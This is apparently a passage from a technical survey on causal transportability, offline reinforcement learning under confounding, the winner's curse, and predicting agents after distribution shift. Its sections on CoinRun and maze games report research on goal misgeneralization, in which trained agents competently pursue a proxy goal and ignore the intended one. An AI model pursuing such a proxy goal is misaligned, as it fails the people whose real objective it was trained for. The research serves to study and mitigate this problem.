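No useful set of inputs is invariant, because the digits that predict $Y$ in the source do not predict it in the same way in the target. An ordinary selection diagram doesn't justify a transfer either, since $Y$ has different causes in the two environments. But both environments compute $Y$ by subtraction, so a program that learns from the source to subtract a second digit from a first can apply that rule to $X_3$ and $X_2$ without any target data, as long as somebody tells it which digits to use.

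Longer calculations can combine several such mechanisms. Suppose $m$ steps of the target calculation match a mechanism somewhere in the source and $u$ steps do not. With $N$ source examples and $n$ target examples, the prediction error above the unavoidable minimum is at most of the order

$$\frac{m\, v^{c+1}}{\epsilon^2 N} + \frac{u\, v^{c+1}}{\epsilon\, n}$$

Here $v$ is the number of values a variable can take, $c$ is the largest number of direct causes of any variable, and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the probability of any combination of values. Source data are usually plentiful, so the matched steps add little error, but each unmatched step must be learned from the few target examples.

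If nobody knows which steps match, the program can build a predictor for every possible matching and keep the one that does best on held-out target data. In the digit example, this means at most 98 candidates. For a target calculation of $L$ steps, the search adds an error of order $\sqrt{L^3 \log L / n}$, so it works well only if $L$ is small compared with the cube root of $n$. $L$ can depend heavily on which mechanisms are available. In Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's construction, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers below 1,000 takes about 3,000 steps if the program learns maximum, minimum and subtraction from the source, but about 30 if it also learns remainders.

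The test task was to compute greatest common divisors of single digits. The source contained the separate operations but not the full calculation. With about 20 target examples, a program using the search predicted almost as well as one given the correct matching. A program that learned from target data alone was still measurably worse after 1,000 examples, and one that pooled all the data without matching the steps did worse still. When the target's last step was an operation missing from the source, the search gave no advantage over learning from target data alone.

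Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's theory concerns predictions rather than actions, and it assumes no unobserved confounders. It therefore doesn't apply to the dosing example, where the hidden gene makes the marker unreliable.

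## Offline reinforcement learning from several confounded datasets

A dosing program that can experiment on its first 50 patients soon learns which inputs are reliable, but many programs can't experiment and must learn from a fixed set of records. This is called offline reinforcement learning. The records often come from somewhere other than the deployment environment, and the people who made the recorded decisions may have known things they didn't write down. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, by Junyi Liao, Hangqi Ren and Zhuoran Yang, presents a single procedure that addresses both problems and chooses a policy.

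### Two datasets that both favour the wrong drug

One of Liao and colleagues' motivating cases is a region responding to a strain of influenza. The region may have records of the same strain from other regions, and its own records of related strains. As an invented example, suppose a program must choose between two drugs for a patient. The program is given the patient's age group $O$, but not whether the patient has an undiagnosed lung disease $W$, which only a later scan reveals. The drugs don't affect $W$.

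```
Shared diagram:                    O → A → R      O → W → R      O → R
Source 1 (other region):           S → W          S → A
Source 2 (this region, old strain): S → R         S → A
```

Lung disease is rarer in the other region, and the older strain responded differently to the drugs. Doctors in both sources also had their own prescribing habits, but a selection node on the action does no harm. In one age group, the recovery rates are:

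| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1, patients without lung disease | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Source 1, patients with lung disease | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Source 1, all patients (20 percent have lung disease) | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Source 2, all patients (60 percent have lung disease) | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Deployment (60 percent have lung disease) | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Drug 1 looks better in each dataset, and pooling them wouldn't change that. But drug 2 is the better choice at deployment. To find this out, the program must take the recovery rates from source 1 and the frequency of lung disease from source 2:

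$$\mathbb{E}^*[R \mid o, do(a)] = \sum_w \mathbb{E}^{1}[R \mid o, a, w]\; P^{2}(w \mid o)$$

This is the same factor-by-factor transport as in the Boston example, except that the program cannot run its own trials to correct a mistake. If the drug also affected $W$, the weights would have to be $P^2(w \mid o, do(a))$.

### Instruments and proxies

So far, the recovery rates in source 1 have been the true effects of the drugs. Suppose instead that doctors there gave drug 2 mainly to patients who looked frail, and didn't record frailty. Drug 2 will then look worse than it is, however many records there are.

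An instrument is a recorded variable that influences the action but has no other connection to the reward. For example, suppose drug 2 was sometimes out of stock. On days when it was in stock, 70 percent of patients received it and 60 percent recovered, while on other days 20 percent received it and 55 percent recovered. If the stock was unrelated to how frail the day's patients were, then moving 50 percent of patients to drug 2 raised the recovery rate by 5 points. The drug itself must therefore add $5/0.5 = 10$ points.

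This reasoning holds only if the drug helps frail and robust patients equally. Liao and colleagues make that assumption by allowing a hidden cause to change the reward only by the same amount for every action. This strong assumption excludes the dosing example, where the hidden gene determined which dose was better.

Their method uses one instrument for the action and another for $W$, which may have hidden causes of its own. Writing $I$ for both instruments, the program looks for a reward function $h$ that satisfies

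$$\mathbb{E}^{1}[\,h(W, A, O) - R \mid O, I\,] = 0$$

The errors of $h$ must average zero for every value of the instruments, but they needn't average zero for each drug given, because frailty influenced who received it. The instruments must also vary enough that only one function meets this condition. A weak instrument makes the estimate very noisy. If the stock had moved only 2 percent of patients to drug 2, the program would divide by 0.02 instead of 0.5, which would magnify errors in the recovery rates 25 times as much.

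A proxy is an imperfect sign of the hidden cause. The drug can't change a patient's temperature at admission, so if patients on drug 2 arrived with higher fevers, the difference comes from how doctors chose who got the drug. A second proxy, such as a nurse's rating, helps to convert that difference in fever into a difference in outcome. Among patients on the same drug, an analyst can compare how much fever and the outcome each change with the rating.

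Liao and colleagues use proxies when the action affects $W$, because the second source must then supply the action's effect on $W$, and that effect may also be confounded. Their conditions, as printed, are too strict because they require one proxy to be independent of both the other proxy and the action, given $O$. The equation meant to remove the confounding then has a solution only if there was no bias to remove. Standard proxy methods instead require both proxies to carry information about the hidden cause. The problem doesn't affect the version they simulate, in which the action does not affect $W$.

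For other diagrams, they suggest first listing every effect that instruments or proxies can recover. A general transportability algorithm then treats those effects as if they came from experiments and either combines them into a formula or reports failure.

### Fitting the reward function

With finite data, the program can't check the average error separately for every value of the instruments. It instead gives each candidate $h$ the loss

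$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}^1\big[(h(W,A,O) - R)\,\theta(O,I)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}^1\big[\theta(O,I)^2\big]$$

Here $\theta$ assigns a weight to each record. If $h$ is correct, the weighted average error is zero for every $\theta$, so the loss is zero. If $h$ is wrong for some values of the instruments, a $\theta$ that emphasizes records with those values makes the loss positive. The last term stops the weights from growing without limit. A similar loss for source 2 penalizes differences between the deployment rewards $g(o,a)$ and the average of $h$ over $W$. The program searches for the $g$ and $h$ that minimize the sum of the two losses.

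The program could now choose the action with the highest estimated reward for each $o$, but a search over actions or policies tends to select those whose value the program has overestimated.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.65. With 100 such actions, it averages about 0.75. In general,

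$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat g(a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat g(a)\big]$$

which is an instance of Jensen's inequality, as *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains. A transported estimate that is unbiased for every single policy therefore stops being unbiased once a program selects the policy with the highest one.

Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and it is also known as the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that even when a model is highly accurate on its training data, optimization can exploit the remaining errors. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two relied on a model-based evaluation subject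 to this bias.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between choosing the best option and estimating how good the chosen one is. If ten actions are all worth 0.5, choosing the one with the highest estimate does no harm, but that estimate will be too high on average. A new estimate from fresh records would average 0.5. When some estimates are noisier than others, the choice can be wrong too. Suppose one action is worth 0.6 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.01, while nine rarely tried actions are worth 0.5 each and their estimates have standard errors of 0.1. One of those nine will have the highest estimate about 79 percent of the time.

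If the program subtracts two standard errors from every estimate before comparing them, this figure falls to about 2 percent. But if one of the rarely tried actions were really worth 0.7, the program would then choose it only about one time in five.

### The policy with the best worst case

Liao and colleagues apply the same caution to whole policies. The program keeps every pair of functions whose loss is within a chosen threshold of the minimum. The reward functions $g$ in these pairs form a confidence set $C$, which contains the true one with high probability if the threshold is large enough. The program then chooses

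$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{g \in C} \; \sum_{o,a} P^*(o)\, \pi(a \mid o)\, g(o,a)$$

For each policy, it finds the function in the set that gives the lowest value, then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Researchers call this approach pessimism. To compute the sum, the engineers also need to know how common each observation is at deployment.

Write $v(\pi)$ for a policy's true value at deployment and $v_{\text{low}}(\pi)$ for its lowest value in the set. If the set contains the true function, then

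$$v(\pi^*) - v(\hat\pi) \;\le\; v(\pi^*) - v_{\text{low}}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; v(\pi^*) - v_{\text{low}}(\pi^*)$$

The first step holds because no policy's true value is below its lowest value in the set, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes this lowest value. The regret is therefore bounded by the uncertainty about the best policy's value alone, so the records only have to cover what the best policy would do.

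When the program fits linear functions with about $d$ features each, the regret is at most of the order

$$B \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $N$ is the number of records in the smallest dataset, so a million records of the new strain don't make up for having only a hundred scans from the region. $B$ measures how far the records differ from the situations and actions that the best policy would produce at deployment. Because the bound shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, halving it takes four times as much data.

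The bound requires that the fitted functions can represent the true ones; otherwise, some error may remain at any sample size. It also leaves out constants, so engineers can't use it to calculate a guaranteed reward. The confidence set accounts only for sampling error. If the diagram is missing a selection node, or frail patients tended to arrive on days when drug 2 was in stock, more data will shrink the set around the wrong function.

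### Several decisions in a row

In a longer task, the program must also know how actions change the state. Liao and colleagues let $W_t$ influence both the reward and the next state at every step, and combine the two sources in the same way:

$$P^*(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, do(a_t)) = \sum_{w} P^{1}(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, w, do(a_t))\; P^{2}(w \mid z_t)$$

The instruments identify only the average next state, but a policy's value usually depends on the whole distribution. For example, two treatments may leave patients equally well on average while one carries a much higher risk of collapse. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the next state is normally distributed around its average, with a known spread. They also assume that the hidden cause does not influence $W_t$. The confidence set then contains complete models of the deployment environment, and the program chooses the policy whose lowest value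 across these models is highest. The regret bound still shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, but grows with the square of the number of steps.

### What the simulations tested

The bandit simulation had six contexts, five actions and a hidden cause of the action, $W$ and the reward. The sequential one had four states, four actions and five steps. Liao and colleagues compared the full method with versions that lacked one or more of its parts. The table shows the results at the largest sample sizes (16,000 records or 32,000 runs per source) for the full method, and the levels at which the others stopped improving:

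| Method | Error in estimated rewards (bandit) | Regret (sequential task) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources combined, with instruments | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| Source 1 only, with instruments | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Both sources combined, without instruments | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| All records pooled, no adjustment | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Source 2 only, with instruments | 0.37 | not tested |

Only the full method kept improving as the data grew, but it needs a lot of data. With 250 records per source, its error in the bandit was about 1.7, far above where even the worst alternative settled. In the sequential task, its regret barely changed when the number of steps rose from 2 to 10, while the errors of the other methods accumulated. Weaker instruments and larger differences between the environments both increased its regret.

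These results support the use of transport and instruments, but they don't test pessimism. The "full method" in the table chose the actions with the highest estimates (planning backwards from the last step in the sequential task). Liao and colleagues describe a pessimistic version and the settings for testing it, but report no results for it. The sequential simulation also breaks two assumptions of the theory, because its states are discrete rather than normally distributed and its hidden cause does influence $W_t$. The method's success there is encouraging, but it doesn't test the bound. In both simulations, the program received a correct diagram and valid instruments, which are the hardest things to obtain in practice.

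### A hidden context that somebody once recorded

A simpler problem arises when the hidden variable is missing only at deployment. Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability*, give the example of a car that must choose a driving style for the weather but has only camera images to go by. The earlier records include the weather itself. In a latent contextual bandit like this one, the reward depends on a context $Z$ that the agent can't see, and the observation $O$ is a sign of it. Only the frequency of each context changes:

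```
S → Z → O → A        Z → R ← A
```

Even so, the expected reward for a given image doesn't carry over, because the same image now goes with a different mix of weather. The transport formula is

$$P^*(r \mid o, do(a)) = \sum_z P(r \mid z, a)\; P^*(z \mid o)$$

The agent never sees $Z$ at deployment, but if $Z$ and $O$ are both 0 or 1, it can work out how common each context is from the observations:

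$$P^*(Z=1) = \frac{P^*(O=1) - P(O=1 \mid Z=0)}{P(O=1 \mid Z=1) - P(O=1 \mid Z=0)}$$

Suppose the camera reports ice on 90 percent of icy trips and 20 percent of clear ones. If it reports ice on 55 percent of trips in the new place, then half of the trips there are icy, compared with 10 percent in the old records. A report of ice was therefore correct a third of the time in the old records, but is correct 82 percent of the time in the new place. If normal driving earns 1 on a clear road and 0 on ice, while cautious driving always earns 0.6, the best response to a report of ice changes from normal to cautious driving.

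Deng and colleagues' agent keeps learning after deployment, so it needs less pessimism. In simulations of the binary case, agents that copied the old estimates did much worse than agents with no earlier data. The agent that used the transport formula avoided this, but didn't clearly beat a standard learner with no earlier data.

For images and other large observations, Deng and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a neural network that estimates the hidden context. The network reuses what was learned from the old records about how contexts produce observations and rewards. On data from a child health study and on images of handwritten digits, an agent using this network reached a low regret in fewer training steps than an agent without earlier data. The network's estimates moved towards the correct distribution on the health data, but not reliably on the digits. In one of the two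 digit tests, they stayed closer to the old environment's distribution, but the agent still had a lower regret than the one without earlier data.

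## CoinRun: when the criterion is met and the trained agent still fails

The programs in the last two cases failed because they could not observe something that affected the reward. In the video game CoinRun, trained agents ran past the coin, the only thing that earned a reward, sometimes when it was in full view. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presented this as one of the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

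### The agent that ran past the coin

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward, and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

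They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2 percent of the levels was enough to make agents miss the coin much less often, and larger shares helped more.

An agent that ignores the coin still touches it sometimes, when the coin lies in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the original experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of the levels, while a simple program that kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

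*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found the same behaviour with a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, so the agent had been hitting the coin by chance. Langosco and colleagues' results are consistent with a weak attraction to the coin, since their agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

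"Run to the end" is only one description of what the network learned. The training algorithm used an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions rose near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor's rule was closer to "move right" than to "go to the wall", so the actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

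Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was heading for some goal, or it was following a fixed rule for reacting to what was in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. A path to the goal's old location had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a mostly random path. Their definition also requires the reward to be low, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never formally specify how low. Calculating these probabilities quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so the diagnosis for CoinRun relies on observing the agent's behavior.

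### Moving the coin passes the test

Langosco and colleagues don't use selection diagrams, and Li and colleagues don't discuss CoinRun, so neither paper applies the criterion for safe changes to this game. Doing so is straightforward. The coin's position is part of the initial state, so the selection node points there. If the image shows the whole state, image and state can share a node:

```
S → Z_1        Z_t → Z_t+1 ← A_t        Z_t → R_t ← A_t        Z_t → A_t
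```

The current image and action then separate $S$ from all later rewards. Moving the coin therefore passes the test for every action, just as moving the box at the start of Sokoban did. (The change fails the test if the coin is off the screen, because its hidden position then connects $S$ to the reward. But the agent that kept jumping against the wall had the coin in view, so a hidden coin can't be the whole explanation.)

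As in Sokoban, though, the theorem covers only inputs that can occur under the optimal policies of both games, and an image with the coin halfway along the level had probability zero in training. The inputs common to both games come only from levels where the coin is at the far end, and the agent acts correctly in those. Running to the end had zero regret in training, so a better optimizer or longer training on the same levels would have had no error to correct.

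This is a problem of identification, like the three clinics with identical records. The training rewards fit both "get the coin" and "get to the end", which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. The problem doesn't depend on neural networks. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that explain a customer's past choices. The customer likes cheap daytime flights without stops, but two past choices also fit someone who hates stops and likes expensive night flights. An assistant that settles on those weights can pick the worst flight available.

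A little information from the new environment can resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and colleagues' program, ACE, used images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person picked the correct one, further training raised the agent's success rate from 59.1 to 71.7 percent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, reached 65.4 percent. The result is hard for others to check because ACE is proprietary to Armstrong and colleagues' own company.

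An agent can succeed without the guarantee. Shah and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at random positions in the last fifth of the level, and these agents went for the coin wherever it was. Images with a coin near the start still had probability zero in training, so the theorem still didn't cover them. The agents succeeded because of how their networks generalize, which the selection diagram doesn't describe.

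### What one level in a hundred is worth

Suppose the engineers put the coin in a random place in 1 percent of training levels. Now every position has a positive probability, so an optimal training policy must go for the coin wherever it is, and the theorem guarantees that this is still optimal when every coin has moved. But training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy. Take an agent that always runs to the end, never fails on an ordinary level and gets 59.1 percent of moved coins by accident. Its average training score is

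$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 0.591 \times 10 = 9.96$$

| Agent | Training (1% of coins moved) | Deployment (all coins moved) |
|---|---|---|
| Always gets the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Runs to the end, gets 59.1% of moved coins | 9.96 | 5.91 |
| Runs to the end, misses every moved coin | 9.90 | 0 |

An agent that ignores the coin loses 0.04 points per level in training and 4.1 at deployment, a hundred times as much, because moved coins are a hundred times as common at deployment. In training, an agent that still dies on some levels would gain as much from surviving four more levels in every thousand as from learning to go for the coin. The problem is also hard to detect from the average training score. If an agent dies on 5 percent of levels, its average over 11,000 levels has a standard error of 0.02, half the 0.04-point loss from ignoring the coin.

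Engineers can find the problem much more easily by scoring the levels with moved coins separately. A hundred such levels are enough to tell a score of 5.9 from 10. The transport formula then gives the deployment score of this particular agent, since only the frequency of moved coins changes. But the engineers must first suspect that the coin's position matters and have some training or test levels in which it varies.

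The arithmetic shows only that a nearly optimal network can ignore the coin. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, moving 2 percent of the coins was enough to produce most of the improvement, even though ignoring the coin would have lowered the score by less than a tenth of a point. Reliance on location was harder to train out in a maze game, where a mouse that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese could be anywhere in a quite large region around that corner.

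### Proxy-distinguishing shifts

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this arithmetic into a general theorem. They start from a true goal and a proxy goal that matches it in most of training but differs elsewhere. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than $C$ below the best possible.

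In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\pi_p$ be a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in every level and falls more than $C$ short in each distinguishing one. Then its expected true reward $V$ satisfies

$$
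\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{train}}(\pi_p) &\ge \max_\pi V_{\text{train}}(\pi) - \alpha \\
V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi_p) &< \max_\pi V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) - \beta C
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because $\pi_p$ loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. If training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it might stop at $\pi_p$. When $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ and $C$ are both 0.5, a policy within 0.01 of the best training score can lose more than 0.25 at deployment.

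Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't draw selection diagrams, but one is easy to draw for this kind of shift. Only the mix of levels changes, so if the level counts as part of the initial state, the selection node points at that state. Their main theorems assume that the agent sees which level it is in. Every such shift therefore passes Li and colleagues' test, including those that cause the worst failures.

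### Training on the levels with the most regret

Since rare levels count for little in an average, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on a different objective. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level $\ell$ is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_\ell \; \Big[ \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \ell) - V(\pi; \ell) \Big]$$

An agent that sees which level it is in could in principle play each one perfectly, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in every mix of levels, including the one at deployment, so the share $\alpha$ no longer matters.

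In practice, a second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on those. Suppose a mouse that always runs to the corner plays 1,000 mazes, and in ten of them the cheese is not on its path. Its regret is zero in 990 mazes and large in the other ten. If the program keeps the ten mazes with the highest regret, the share of informative mazes rises from 1 to 100 percent. Once the mouse has learned to go to the cheese, its regret in those mazes drops and the program selects others.

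Choosing the levels with the lowest reward instead would work less well. Every policy gets zero reward in a maze where the cheese is walled off, so the program would keep choosing that maze even though the mouse can't learn anything from it. A program that chooses levels with high regret would skip the maze, because the regret there is also zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games:

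| Game | True goal | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys |

They compared training on a fixed mix of levels with two regret-based methods. One is a version of PLR, a curriculum generator also used in the Sokoban experiments, which stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it stores. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and included 0 and 100 percent for comparison.

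With a fixed mix, agents pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every game. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when the share was 1 percent, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL did very well in all three games at every share above zero when it received the exact regret, calculated by a program that solves each maze.

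Engineers usually don't know the exact regret, so practical versions estimate it as the agent's best score so far in a level minus its current average there. This estimate can be too low in Keys and Chests, where distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests. If an agent has never opened more than one chest in such a level and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than training on the fixed mix.

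The regret-based methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare, because a method can't replay a level it has never encountered. When the training levels included none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. The adversary in the theorem can choose any level, but a real one can vary only what its designers allow. The method also needs the reward to be correct in these unusual levels. This holds in CoinRun, where the game awards the points wherever the coin is, but it may not hold for a reward function that engineers wrote for ordinary situations.

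Other researchers have had the same difficulty estimating regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the practical estimates do not correlate with regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a new estimate that is better at finding challenging levels, and a level generator that receives more frequent feedback. Together these consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in large environments. The paper aimed to improve generalization overall, so it is still unclear how much its methods would help with proxy goals.

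### Predicting which goal a network will pursue

If training can't rule out every proxy goal, it would help to know in advance which one an agent is likely to learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested the agents in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on as a goal.

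Training did not determine which of two unfamiliar objects an agent should prefer, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. For agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second stage, even for features that the second-stage object lacked.

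Brown and Young's model predicts these preferences from the training history alone. In the simplest case, an agent starts with no preferences and trains on one object $g$ until its preferences settle. The value it then gives to another object $x$, relative to $g$, is

$$\frac{\text{value}(x)}{\text{value}(g)} = \frac{x^\top K g}{g^\top K g}$$

Here $x$ and $g$ are lists of zeros and ones that record each object's colour and shape. The matrix $K$ describes how much each feature counts and how far the network confuses one feature with another. If shape has a weight of 3, colour has a weight of 1 and there is no confusion, an agent trained on a red cross gives a blue cross three quarters of the red cross's value and a red ring one quarter. Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents trained on one object, and it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

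The weights don't seem to carry over from one experiment to another. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually counted for more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young attribute their result to the type of network they used, and they tested only one type, with one training algorithm and one run for each training history. Engineers would therefore have to estimate $K$ by training and testing many agents similar to their own.

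## Predicting a medical AI's decision after a shift

Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences because they had trained hundreds of similar agents. Engineers more often have one agent and a record of its training. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much we can infer from such a record about the agent's choices in a new environment. Even with unlimited data and a fully competent agent, the record can be consistent with every possible choice.

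### What the observer assumes

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings, and always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They don't claim that such a model is stored in the network. Borrowing an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they compare the agent to a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us guess what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not they hold that belief.

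They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its internal model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. If $\hat P$ stands for the internal model's probabilities and $V$ for all the recorded variables, then

$$\hat P(V \mid do(a)) = P(V \mid do(a)) \quad \text{for every decision } a$$

This is a reasonable idealization for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. It does not directly constrain the model's predictions in any other environment.

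The observer knows the same probabilities, which requires a record in which the agent sometimes tried each decision.

To compare two decisions after a shift, the observer looks at the preference gap, which is the difference between their expected utilities in the agent's internal model:

$$\Delta(a, a') = \hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid \text{shift}, do(a)] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid \text{shift}, do(a')]$$

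Utility $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer doesn't know which internal model the agent has, so they must consider every model that fits the record. An agent is weakly predictable if at least one decision isn't the best choice in any of these models, so the observer can rule it out. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one. When there are only two decisions, the definitions are equivalent.

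### Two models that fit the same patients

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI gives patients treatment 0 or treatment 1. Blood pressure $Z$ is 0 or 1, and $Y=1$ if the patient recovers. A hidden trait, such as fitness or attitude to health, divides the patients into five groups of equal size:

| Group | Blood pressure in training | Recovers on treatment 0 | Recovers on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
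| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 percent, so treatment 1 is the better choice in training. The AI then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at $Z=1$. (The paper calls this level "improved" blood pressure in one example and "high" in another, but the arithmetic is the same.)

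Groups 1 and 4 had this blood pressure already, so their outcomes don't change. Nobody has seen groups 2, 3 and 5 at $Z=1$, and the internal model could predict anything for them. Here are two possibilities, with the groups that recover once $Z$ is fixed at 1:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | group 4 only (0.2) | groups 1, 3, 4 and 5 (0.8) |
| Model B | groups 2, 3, 4 and 5 (0.8) | groups 1 and 4 (0.4) |

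Both models reproduce the training table exactly. An AI with model A keeps giving treatment 1, while an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. The record also doesn't show which model correctly describes the patients. If the AI has model B and the patients respond as in model A, it will cure 20 percent of them when it could have cured 80 percent.

### Deriving the limits

The observer can still use the outcomes of groups 1 and 4 to put limits on the value of each treatment. On treatment 1, both groups recover, and together they make up 40 percent of all patients. The other 60 percent might all recover or all stay ill, so the value of treatment 1 is between 0.4 and 1.0. On treatment 0, only group 4 is certain to recover and only group 1 is certain not to, so the value is between 0.2 and 0.8. These are the limits of Manski and Robins from the Boston case, applied to the AI's internal model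 instead of the world.

For the smallest possible preference gap, take the lowest value of one treatment and the highest value of the other:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min \Delta(1, 0) &= 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4 \\
\min \Delta(0, 1) &= 0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8
\end{aligned}
$$

The observer could rule out treatment 0 if the first number were above zero, and treatment 1 if the second were. Both are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment.

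Model B attains the limit of −0.4. Model A gives treatment 0 a disadvantage of only 0.6, so the limit of −0.8 requires another model, in which groups 2, 3 and 5 all recover on treatment 1 and none recovers on treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that limits of this kind can always be attained, so no other analysis of the same data can improve on them.

Their general formula, for an outcome of 0 or 1 and an agent that sees nothing else about the patient, is

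$$\min \Delta(a, a') = P(Z{=}z, Y{=}1 \mid do(a)) + P(Z{=}z, Y{=}0 \mid do(a')) - 1$$

We can use this to work out how much evidence the observer would need. Let $p$ be the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure, and let $r_a$ be the recovery rate among them on treatment $a$. If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the observer can rule out $a'$ in favour of $a$ exactly when

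$$r_a - r_{a'} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

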